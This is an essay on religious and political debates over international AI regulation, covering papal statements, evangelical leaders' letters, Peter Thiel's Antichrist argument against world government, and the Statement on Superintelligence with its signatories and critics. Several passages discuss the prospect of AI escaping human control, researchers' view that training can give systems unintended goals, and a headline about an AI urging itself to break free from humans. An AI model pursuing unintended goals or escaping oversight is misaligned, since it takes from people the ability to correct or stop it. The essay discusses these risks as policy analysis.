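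The US bishops have lobbied for domestic AI regulation based on the Vatican's teaching. In June 2025 the chairmen of six of their committees wrote to Congress with principles for AI policy on subjects such as work, family life and war.

In November 2025, Pope Leo XIV wrote on X that people who build AI should make moral discernment a fundamental part of their work. He did not mention laws or treaties. Marc Andreessen, a well-known Silicon Valley investor who opposes most AI regulation, replied with a mocking image, which he deleted after other users criticised him.

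### Does the Vatican understand the technology?

Critics who doubt the Vatican's competence can point to the G7 address, in which Francis said that generative AI "searches big data for information" and puts it together in the required style. But a language model normally produces text piece by piece, using billions of numerical values adjusted during training, and searches for information only if someone has connected it to a search tool. Francis also said that such systems do not develop new analyses or concepts. Six months earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had reported in *Nature* that a language model, combined with a program that tested its suggestions, had found solutions to a mathematical problem better than any known before.

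These mistakes weaken the case for regulation less than one might expect. Francis wanted people to keep control of important decisions because people can be held responsible for them. That reason does not depend on AI being unoriginal, and if AI is more capable than he thought, the question of control becomes more pressing. But underestimating AI can still lead to the wrong rules. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them" (45). Many researchers who fear superintelligence would dispute this, because they think training can give a system goals that nobody intended. If they are right, a treaty would have to cover how companies train and test AI, as well as make them accountable for how people use it.

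### Would rival states comply?

Critics who call the popes naive usually make Vance's point about China. It is a good argument against a pause by one country, but Francis asked for an agreement that would bind many. Rivals normally use treaties to accept limits that neither would accept alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missile defences in 1972. That treaty worked partly because each side could watch the other's launch sites and radars by satellite. Satellites would show much less of a model's training. Neither Francis's message nor his G7 address explains how states would check on each other, and the popes have not shown how a treaty would be enforced.

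The Holy See's record on nuclear weapons supports the sceptics. It signed and ratified the UN treaty banning them in September 2017, on the first day it could. Dozens of countries have joined since, but no country with nuclear weapons has. An AI treaty with the same pattern of support would leave out the countries that matter most.

The Vatican also has little direct access to China. The two have no diplomatic relations because the Vatican recognises Taiwan, although they have had an agreement on the appointment of bishops since 2018. The Vatican is an observer in the UN General Assembly, so it can speak but cannot vote for a negotiating mandate.

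### Is the Church too close to AI companies?

This suspicion has some basis, because Olah helped present the encyclical after executives from Google, Amazon and Meta had met Leo that spring. Anthropic sells AI models, and appearing beside the pope helps a company that wants people to see it as responsible. But Olah is also a well-known researcher on what happens inside neural networks, so the Vatican had a reason besides publicity to invite him.

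The documents of 2023 and 2025 do not read like the work of an institution captured by companies. Francis rejected simply trusting developers, and the cardinals directly attacked the power of large AI companies. But a company loses little by associating with a critic whose demands are general. The relationship would become a real problem if the Vatican softened a specific demand, such as limits on training, after a company objected.

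### What governments have done

Popes have sometimes had an undisputed influence on governments. When Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over islands in the far south, John Paul II's envoys mediated, and the two governments signed a peace treaty at the Vatican in 1984. In 2014 Barack Obama and Raúl Castro both publicly thanked Francis for helping the United States and Cuba restore relations. In both cases the governments reached an agreement and confirmed the pope's part in it.

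The record on AI is much thinner. Francis's appearance at the G7 made headlines because no pope had spoken there before, but the leaders did not adopt his one specific demand. States have not authorized negotiations on the general treaty he asked for. The closest equivalent is the Council of Europe's convention, which negotiators had been working on for more than a year when he made his appeal.

The Holy See helped draft that convention but had not signed it as of late October 2026. Vatican City has had its own AI guidelines since January 2025. Signing the convention would not bring in the United States or China, but it is one of the few steps towards binding international rules that a pope can take without first persuading another government.

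## American evangelicals and the religious argument against world government

American evangelicals matter to an AI treaty because many senators who would vote on it depend on their support. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. White evangelicals make up roughly three in ten Republican voters, and about eight in ten of them voted for Donald Trump in 2024. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, had 12.7 million members in 2025, according to Ross's *5 takeaways from Dallas* (2025). Its membership had fallen for eighteen years, however. Some evangelical pastors also have direct access to the president. If they called an AI treaty a step towards world government, few Republican senators would want to vote for it.

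### What evangelical leaders have asked for

In April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call, the Southern Baptists' public-policy office, the ERLC, presented a statement on AI signed by more than 60 leaders and experts. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, its twelve points include a warning about AI in war and a rule against assigning technology human "worth, dignity, or moral agency". Russell Moore, who then ran the office, said no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI.

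Delegates to the Southern Baptists' annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023, which The Baptist Paper describes as the first definitive statement on AI ethics by a national denomination. The resolution calls for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, and also welcomes the opportunities, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. A former head of the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions are not binding on Southern Baptists but are a serious indicator of what the denomination agrees on.

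Southern Baptists have been more specific about other harms from technology. In June 2025 they endorsed bans on online pornography by a huge majority, according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Vote to Denounce Sports Betting, Endorse Bans on Online Porn* (2025). A year later they affirmed the importance of in-person church as technology grows, the Baptist Messenger reported.

On 21 May 2025, two pastors with ties to Trump wrote him a letter. Johnnie Moore (not Russell Moore of the ERLC) had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and leads the Congress of Christian Leaders. Samuel Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Fox News reported that eighteen pastors and faith leaders initially signed the letter.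 The online list has since grown to 32 names, including Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

The letter is also the Congress of Christian Leaders' main text on AI. Its one concrete suggestion is that Trump convene an advisory council, or use an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, with people of faith and ethicists taking part (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). The pastors also want America to develop AI that cures diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They do not ask for a law to prevent such machines, or for a treaty. On foreign policy, they say only that the United States and its "friends" should win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win."

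These wishes conflict because America may lose the race if it declines to build superhuman machines and a rival goes ahead. An agreement with China could resolve the conflict, but the pastors did not propose one, perhaps because they thought Trump would reject it.

Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, a secular group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, sent the letter to journalists. The pastors may have written exactly what they believe, but the institute helped them reach the public. Evangelicals have since signed broader joint texts on AI.

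Later letters were more specific but still concerned domestic policy. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* reports that in November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. A separate coalition, which included the National Association of Evangelicals, urged the House to rein in chatbots.

### Four religious reasons and where they lead

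Evangelicals usually begin with Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image. They conclude, as *Antiqua et Nova* does, that a machine cannot be a moral agent and that a person must answer for what it does. This supports domestic rules on liability, or on chatbots that pose as people. It can also support an international rule on autonomous weapons, because enemy soldiers bear God's image too. The argument weakens if Christians identify the image of God with intelligence, because a very intelligent machine might then seem to share it. Russell Moore (2025) told his readers in *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* that they needed to rethink how they talk about the subject.

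The second reason is idolatry, the worship of something people have made in place of God. The Southern Baptists' 2023 resolution says that "God alone has the power to create life", and some Catholic theologians also see a godlike machine as an idol. Taken strictly, this is a reason to stop building such a machine regardless of what China does, since a sin is still a sin if a rival commits it first. But it is a poor basis for law, because Baptists have traditionally opposed governments that enforce religious duties, and China's ruling party is officially atheist.

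Stewardship is less one-sided, because evangelicals often understand the dominion over the earth that Genesis gives humans as a duty both to develop it and to look after it. Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez had the first duty in mind when they praised science and called for new cures. The second is a reason not to build machines that people cannot control, because nobody can be a responsible steward of something that does not follow instructions. A machine that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere, so stewardship supports an international rule on superintelligence better than the other three reasons do.

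Protecting children is mostly an argument for domestic rules. Deuteronomy tells parents to teach God's commands to their children. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby group, cites this passage in The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026). He objects to chatbots that act as teenagers' moral counsellors and confidants. A state legislature or Congress can deal with that. A treaty that tried to do so might lose support, because home-schooling parents used the same appeal to parental authority against the UN disability convention in 2012. Child protection could therefore divide evangelicals over a treaty, even though it is the cause that most easily unites them on domestic policy.

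### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

The best-known religious argument against global AI rules comes from Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He also financed JD Vance's Senate campaign. *Why Peter Thiel is talking about the Antichrist and Armageddon* (Kristian, 2025) describes him as a Lutheran. The ACTS 17 Collective, an evangelical group, hosted his four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. He repeated them in Rome in March 2026, and wrote two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*.

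In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who gains power over the world before Christ returns. Armageddon is the last battle in the Book of Revelation, but Peter Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe that could destroy civilisation. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he began with two old stories in which a charismatic man takes over the world, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the other by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. He thinks neither writer explains convincingly why people let this happen.

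Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied the explanation. After 1945 people could imagine humanity destroying itself, and a 1946 film presented the choice as "one world or none". A leader who constantly talked about catastrophe could frighten people into giving up freedoms they would otherwise defend. He would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

AI fits this story well because controlling it might require extensive surveillance. Thiel cites "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if some invention made mass destruction easy, the world might need effective global governance and extremely thorough policing. Thiel concludes that to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and that an authority able to do this could control the whole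 world.

Thiel's other reasons are about power. People who live under a bad government today can sometimes leave, and other countries can oppose it. Under a world state there would be nowhere to go and no other country to resist it, and Thiel compares it to "East Germany with no escape". Christians believe that all people are sinful, so they have a particular reason to distrust power that nobody can check. Thiel expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian, so seemingly good intentions offer no protection. A world state might also fail to make AI safe, even after everyone had surrendered their freedom.

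Thiel does not deny that AI is dangerous. He wants a narrow path between the two disasters, but thinks people should worry more about the world state because hardly anyone does. At Oxford in 2023 he suggested that a world state might be worse than Armageddon, according to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes recordings of the 2025 lectures, in which he called Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". He also counted tax treaties and financial sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system".

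In July 2026, Thiel said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that Pope Leo XIV's calls for AI rules would slow America down and help China, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. Like Vance's doubts about a pause, this objection has much less force against a treaty that also binds China.

### Why the argument sounds familiar

Many evangelicals already knew a version of this story. In Religion News Service's *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, the theologian Michael Christensen recalls growing up with sermons about the last days and films about secret police and global control. Pat Robertson, who founded the Christian Broadcasting Network, warned of a plot to establish a world government in his 1991 bestseller *The New World Order*. In the *Left Behind* novels, which began in 1995 and sold tens of millions of copies, the Antichrist becomes secretary-general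 of the United Nations. Readers of those books might well be suspicious of a UN agency that inspected data centres.

Christensen adds that he and many others had given up this kind of speculation by the turn of the millennium, so one cannot assume that most evangelicals still think this way. But Thiel's case does not depend on prophecy, because a senator who never thinks about the Antichrist can still fear a government that nobody can leave. Jerry Bowyer, an economist who has followed Thiel's thinking for years, defends it on roughly these grounds in WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*. He thinks that people who fear the risks of freedom too much will hand power to a "global-planning elite".

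### What other Christians reply

Several theologians think that Thiel misreads the Bible. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, argues that "Antichrist or Armageddon" is a false choice, because in scripture the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and perishes in it. The *katechon* is the mysterious "restrainer" who holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Farrow accuses Thiel and Wolfe of giving this role to technology entrepreneurs, when what needs restraining is the lust for power, which entrepreneurs have too. A writer for Seen & Unseen points out that in John's letters the spirit of the Antichrist is the refusal to acknowledge Christ, a definition that gives no more reason to suspect regulators than investors.

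These replies weaken the theological argument against world government more than the political one. World government might still be a terrible idea even if the Bible doesn't warn against it.

Maginnis makes a different objection, which is harder for Thiel to answer. He takes the warning about a comforting administrator seriously, but says Thiel exempts Palantir, whose surveillance systems are among the most powerful in the West. Whoever first controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate the world without a treaty or the UN. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to restrict AI companies as well as governments. Maginnis is wary of the international institutions working on AI governance and wants America to stay ahead of China, and he does not conclude that there should be a treaty.

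Thiel's financial interests also make people suspicious. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, but thinks the theory prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a rule with an opponent who regards it as the Antichrist's work. In Yandle's terms, Thiel could be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, with a moral and a financial motive for the same position. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* reports that Paolo Benanti, the priest behind the Rome Call, compared the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change".

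Russell Moore took the opposite side from Thiel on the pope's warning. In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (2026), he called the encyclical a protest that "this Protestant can gladly join". He was endorsing Leo's view of what it means to be human, which does not amount to endorsing a treaty.

### Would a treaty create a world state?

An ordinary treaty is very different from what Thiel describes. States join by consent, keep their own courts and armies, and can usually leave. International inspectors have checked civilian nuclear sites for decades under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this has not led to a world government. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later built a bomb. This suggests that treaties are more likely to be too weak than to become tyrannical.

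An AI treaty could also require far less surveillance than Thiel fears. Training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors could monitor those buildings without monitoring everyone's computers. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could begin by inspecting each other's data centres.

But supporters of a treaty cannot dismiss the argument entirely. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If ordinary computers could one day produce a dangerous model, a ban would either fail or require much wider surveillance. The right to leave is also a problem, because a country that left could build the system the others had given up. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even in a country outside the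 agreement. That would impose the ban on a country without its consent.

The religious argument against world government is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban that countries have no right to leave, and much weaker against a limited agreement on large data centres. Governments could address the fear behind it in the terms of any treaty, by restricting inspections to sites above a certain size, letting the treaty expire unless they renewed it, and giving no international body its own police.

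Thiel told the Hoover Institution that trade treaties may be worth having, provided that people who do not believe in free trade negotiate them. The same principle would put people who distrust world government on the American team negotiating an AI treaty. Such people already have a say when the Senate votes on a treaty, because approval requires a two-thirds majority.

### The effect in Washington

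There is no public evidence that the pastors' letter led Trump to set up the council they wanted. Religious groups may have had more success in Congress, which left the override of state AI laws out of the 2025 defence bill, though Republican governors and many state attorneys general had also opposed the override. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety, said outspoken faith leaders had helped its work. He had an interest in saying so, but he also deals with the legislators concerned.

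In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), the prevailing view in the White House was still that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly.

The subject reached a wider evangelical audience that September. *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), from CBN News, the network that Robertson founded, reported that leaders of both parties were promising closer scrutiny of AI's dangers. Russell Moore urged readers to take AI executives' warnings seriously in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026). In *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, Munroe (2026) wrote that people should be "screaming from the rooftops". Aaron's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* (2026)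 reported that Trump called the alarm a hoax and repeated his opposition to slowing AI down. Vance sounded more worried that week and warned of a "Frankenstein", according to CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). His remark was not a policy commitment, and nothing links it to the pastors.

Thiel's influence on the administration is also hard to show, despite his ties to Vance. At the United Nations in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI, citing national independence and sovereignty. Republicans who share that view can oppose a treaty for reasons unrelated to the Antichrist, so the theologians who answer Thiel may not change many Senate votes.

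## The Statement on Superintelligence and the commentators who signed it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had brought the pastors' letter to journalists that May, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a 30-word call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, signed it. So did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Paolo Benanti, the priest behind the Rome Call. The Statement calls for a legal ban, which the Rome Call does not. It does not mention a treaty, and the signatories disagree about whether there should be one.

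### Two conditions and no judge

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that "it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

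In the first condition, "it" means the development of superintelligence, so scientists would have to agree in advance that building the machine will be safe. Control is a separate requirement, and a machine that treated people well but that nobody could correct or switch off would not meet it. The word "broad" allows for some dissent, but the text does not specify how much, or which scientists count. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies that the ban would restrict. The UN's scientific panel could perhaps report on expert opinion, though its terms of reference do not let it tell governments what to do.

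Public buy-in is even harder to establish. A government could look for it in an election, a referendum or an opinion poll, and the results might differ. It is also unclear which countries' publics count. If all of them do, Chinese opinion matters as much as American opinion, and no institution could measure both in a way that both governments would accept. Meeting the two conditions would also permit lifting the ban but not require it, since the wording is "not lifted before".

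The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and sets no technical threshold above which a model counts as too powerful. Journalists writing on the day of the launch differed about whom it addressed. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* (2025) described a request to governments around the world, while O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, thought it was aimed squarely at technology companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, told O'Brien that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in, which would mean a national ban, at least at first.

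### An earlier text that did ask for a treaty

Less than six weeks before the launch, Tegmark and Benanti had helped write a longer appeal at the Vatican. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a participant's account, describes how the group met in September for a conference on human fraternity and argued over the text line by line. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, and Stuart Russell, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed online.

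*Fraternity in the age of AI* sets almost the same two conditions for developing superintelligence as the Statement: broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent". It also calls for a "binding international treaty" and an independent institution "with enforcement powers". LeggeZero compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests it could inspect large AI laboratories as the agency inspects civilian nuclear sites.

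The October statement kept the ban but left out the means of enforcing it, probably because a short text can attract more signatories. Bannon was unlikely to sign a proposal for an international inspectorate, and some evangelicals might have seen it as the world government they fear. According to the preamble, the aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Tegmark told Beck's listeners that many worried people had kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites, and that the statement would show them they were not alone.

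### Recruiting the signatories

The institute drew on people it already knew. Benanti, Bengio, Russell, Hinton and Harari had all worked on or followed the Vatican appeal, and the musician will.i.am had endorsed it. Johnnie Moore, one of the two pastors who wrote to Trump in May, repeated that letter's warning about machines beyond human control, but went further and called creating them immoral and "completely unnecessary".

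The organisers also looked for new allies. O'Brien describes including Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, at a time when Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign. Anyone else could sign online. Within hours of the launch, Beck read the statement aloud on his programme and told his audience where to find it.

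L'Indipendente counted more than 800 signatures at the launch, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000 on the same day. The total had reached at least 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The range of signatories is more remarkable than their number. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names scientists, evangelical leaders, actors, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was America's highest-ranking military officer. The Future of Life Institute's website dates the announcement to March 2026. According to the institute's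 newsletter, the signatories also include several British and European parliamentarians, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Most signatories who explained their reasons distinguished useful AI tools from machines that would replace or rule people. Their reasons otherwise differed. Robinson wrote about human rights and Moore about morality, while Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned of "power without moral restraint". Their support for the same statement resembles the agreement on a rule that Sunstein described, but officials could not apply this rule yet because nobody has settled what it covers or who enforces it.

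### The signatories in China

The Chinese signatures matter more than their small number suggests, because a ban that only Americans and Europeans supported would be of little use. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed. So did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher in Beijing. The institute also lists Peng Zhang, apparently the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, among the company executives who signed.

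Zeng gave his reasons in April 2026 at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill with Tegmark and Xue. According to Pekingnology, he said that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, that there was no practical way to do so, and that the world was not ready for it. He also complained that companies exaggerate how well today's AI understands.

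These scholars do not speak for their government, but Xue and Zeng have advised it. That makes them useful contacts for supporters of a treaty, but it also makes opponents suspicious of them. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026).

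### Bannon's ban without China's consent

Bannon was a White House strategist in Trump's first term and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. His objections to AI are mostly about jobs and power. By May 2026 he had been warning Trump's supporters for more than a year that AI could devastate employment, Axios reported. That September he told a meeting in Washington that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Sanders, a socialist who has said much the same about the very rich for decades, had just left the same stage.

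They disagree completely about China. Seven weeks before the statement appeared, Bannon told a conservative conference that the greatest external threat to America was in Beijing and that everything else was a sideshow. He wanted the United States to "hard decouple starting tomorrow morning" (Stepman, 2025, *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It 'Existential' Threat*). Someone with that view will not trust a Chinese promise to stop building superintelligence, but if only American companies stopped, a Chinese company might build it first.

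Bannon's solution, which involves no agreement with China, is to make the country unable to build superintelligence. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he demanded that the United States "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. That would mean no American chips, including smuggled ones, and no copying of American technology. Only then would he turn to regulating AI at home. He thinks Congress would take too long and wants the president to act alone, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

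The plan is consistent, but it relies heavily on export controls. The quarantine would have to work for as long as the ban lasted, and Chinese companies already make their own AI chips and train capable models. Cutting them off would slow them down, but it would also give them a stronger reason to replace American suppliers. Meanwhile, the ban would stop American companies from advancing, which would make it easier for China to catch up. The next president could also cancel the arrangement, because it would rest on executive orders. A chip embargo might be more useful as pressure for a treaty than as a replacement for one, but Bannon has not proposed using it that way.

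### Beck's question about China

Glenn Beck, a radio host who founded the conservative media company Blaze Media, was worried about superintelligence before the statement existed. In July 2025, after Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4, he told his audience that this was the last year "before things get really weird". The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) reported his warning and became part of the record of a House of Representatives hearing a few days later.

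On the day of the launch, Glenn Beck explained in an interview with Tegmark why he had signed (*Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*). He told listeners that AI was nothing to fear as long as "it is a tool and you are the master", but he feared that superintelligence would reverse the relationship and make people slaves. He also thought that some people in Silicon Valley believed they were creating a god and wanted to meet it.

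Beck repeatedly asked how anyone could stop superintelligence when China was racing towards it too. Tegmark replied that there are two races. In one, the United States and China compete for economic and military dominance with AI tools they can control. The other is a "suicide race" to build a machine that would take power from both. He compared the second to nuclear war, which the Americans and Soviets avoided without needing to trust each other, because each knew it would be suicide and knew that the other side understood this too. Beck accepted this, and added that China's leaders were "control freaks" who would not want a machine to run their country.

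The comparison is weaker than it sounded on the radio. Fear of destruction kept the superpowers from using nuclear weapons but not from building tens of thousands of them, and the statement is about building superintelligence. Limiting the arsenals took treaties and ways of checking compliance. A government can also be sure that a nuclear war would be a disaster, while a government or company with a nearly finished superintelligence might persuade itself that it alone could control it. Tegmark's argument explains why China might want an agreement, but it does not show that both countries could manage without one.

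Beck himself did not call for a treaty in the interview. That December he proposed amending the US Constitution to deny AI legal personhood, according to The Blaze's *18 months to dystopia* (2025). The amendment would prevent an AI from owning a company or claiming rights in an American court, but it would not stop anyone from building AI.

### Benanti, Robinson and Rice

Of the five, Benanti has supported a treaty most explicitly, because he helped draft the Vatican appeal. The appeal also best explains why he signed the Statement. It says that AI should be "a tool, not an authority", and that building a system people cannot control is morally unacceptable, so the law must prohibit it.

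Hardin quotes Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, as saying that AI could advance human rights and help to protect the planet, but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She did not mention a treaty in those remarks, but a month earlier she had signed a separate appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

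Rice's position is harder to determine. Hardin quotes more than a dozen signatories, but not her. A biography published by the U.S. Department of Defense says she advises the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on what AI means for national security and geopolitics. As Obama's adviser, she helped prepare the 2015 understanding in which the United States and China promised not to steal each other's business secrets by hacking. She therefore knows how such a promise can be made and how much people later doubted that China had kept it. Her signature suggests that she supports a conditional ban, but it doesn't show whether she supports a treaty.

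### Conservatives for and against a deal with China

Some conservatives want an agreement, and they usually present it as a hard bargain between rivals. Beall, who signed the statement, told Congress four months before its launch that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said America should outcompete China commercially and militarily, but that a narrow treaty might be possible if both sides could verify it.

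An opinion piece in Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, made a more specific proposal for Trump's May 2026 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The piece agreed with critics that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips. But it argued that an AI threat from a Chinese company would also endanger Beijing, so the two governments could cooperate on that danger without trusting each other and compete on everything else. It asked for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and for an official on each side with the power to work out the details. Bannon makes the same complaints about China but reaches the opposite conclusion.

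Others were bolder. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" when Xi came to Washington in September. Dugan, an independent AI researcher writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, proposed a "Big Beautiful Treaty" that would cover exports from Taiwan, a joint force against rogue AI and a safety pledge for research on AI that improves itself. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised the president for bringing China into negotiations to stop AI development abroad that could threaten Americans. That wording leaves open whether America would accept the same limits.

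On the other side, Grogan (2026) argued in Townhall that America would keep its lead only if it kept building data centres and chips. He dismissed Sanders's panel as "performative outrage" and warned that following such views would lead to a future dominated by Chinese AI. Like Vance's doubts about a pause, this is an objection to America slowing down unilaterally.

On the left, Sanders took the clearest position. In April, Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he could not understand how anyone could ignore scientists' warnings about losing control of AI. In September he asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He and Bannon made their demands at the same meeting, which the Future of Life Institute hosted to promote a later declaration by a coalition of organisations.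 Their demands conflicted, because Bannon wanted to cut China off.

### Would a lasting ban need a world authority?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, made the most serious objection within days of the launch. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he thought the text was easy to sign only because it doesn't say how it would be implemented. He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination, and that enough coordination to prevent it might create an organisation whose power nobody could check. Peter Thiel has a similar worry, which he frames in terms of the Antichrist. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

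Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The writer Scott Alexander also defended making a general demand first and working out the policy afterwards. Ball replied, correctly, that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement. A factory inspector can see a child at a machine, and a country that bans child labour does not risk its survival if a neighbour still allows it. Another defender of the statement pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating a central authority. That approach works for medicines because one country's unsafe drug mostly harms its own patients, but it works much less well for a technology that could harm everyone.

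The Vatican appeal, which Tegmark helped to write, suggests a better answer. It asks for an independent oversight institution, which would have much less power than Ball fears if it only inspected large AI laboratories, as in LeggeZero's example. But the organisers cannot give this answer for all the signatories, because Bannon and others have not agreed to it. The coalition was possible because the statement left this issue out, and as a result the signatories have no common reply to Ball, their strongest critic.

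Ball also objected to the conditions themselves. He said he would have kept silent if the text had simply rejected superintelligence forever, but he did not see how research could continue under a ban that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, since he had assumed the conditions were a compromise for people like Ball. The difficulty is real, because some scientists will probably say that only a superintelligence can show how a superintelligence behaves, even though they can learn something from weaker systems and from theory.

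### A vague target and a distant one

Critics can also attack the definition of superintelligence. The preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin's announcement says "most", which is a much lower threshold. A developer may not know whether a model meets either definition until it has trained the model. One reader who signed would have preferred to ban human-level AI as well, because an AI that equalled people could surpass them as soon as someone gave it more hardware. A workable law would probably have to use something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, even though this would sometimes stop harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

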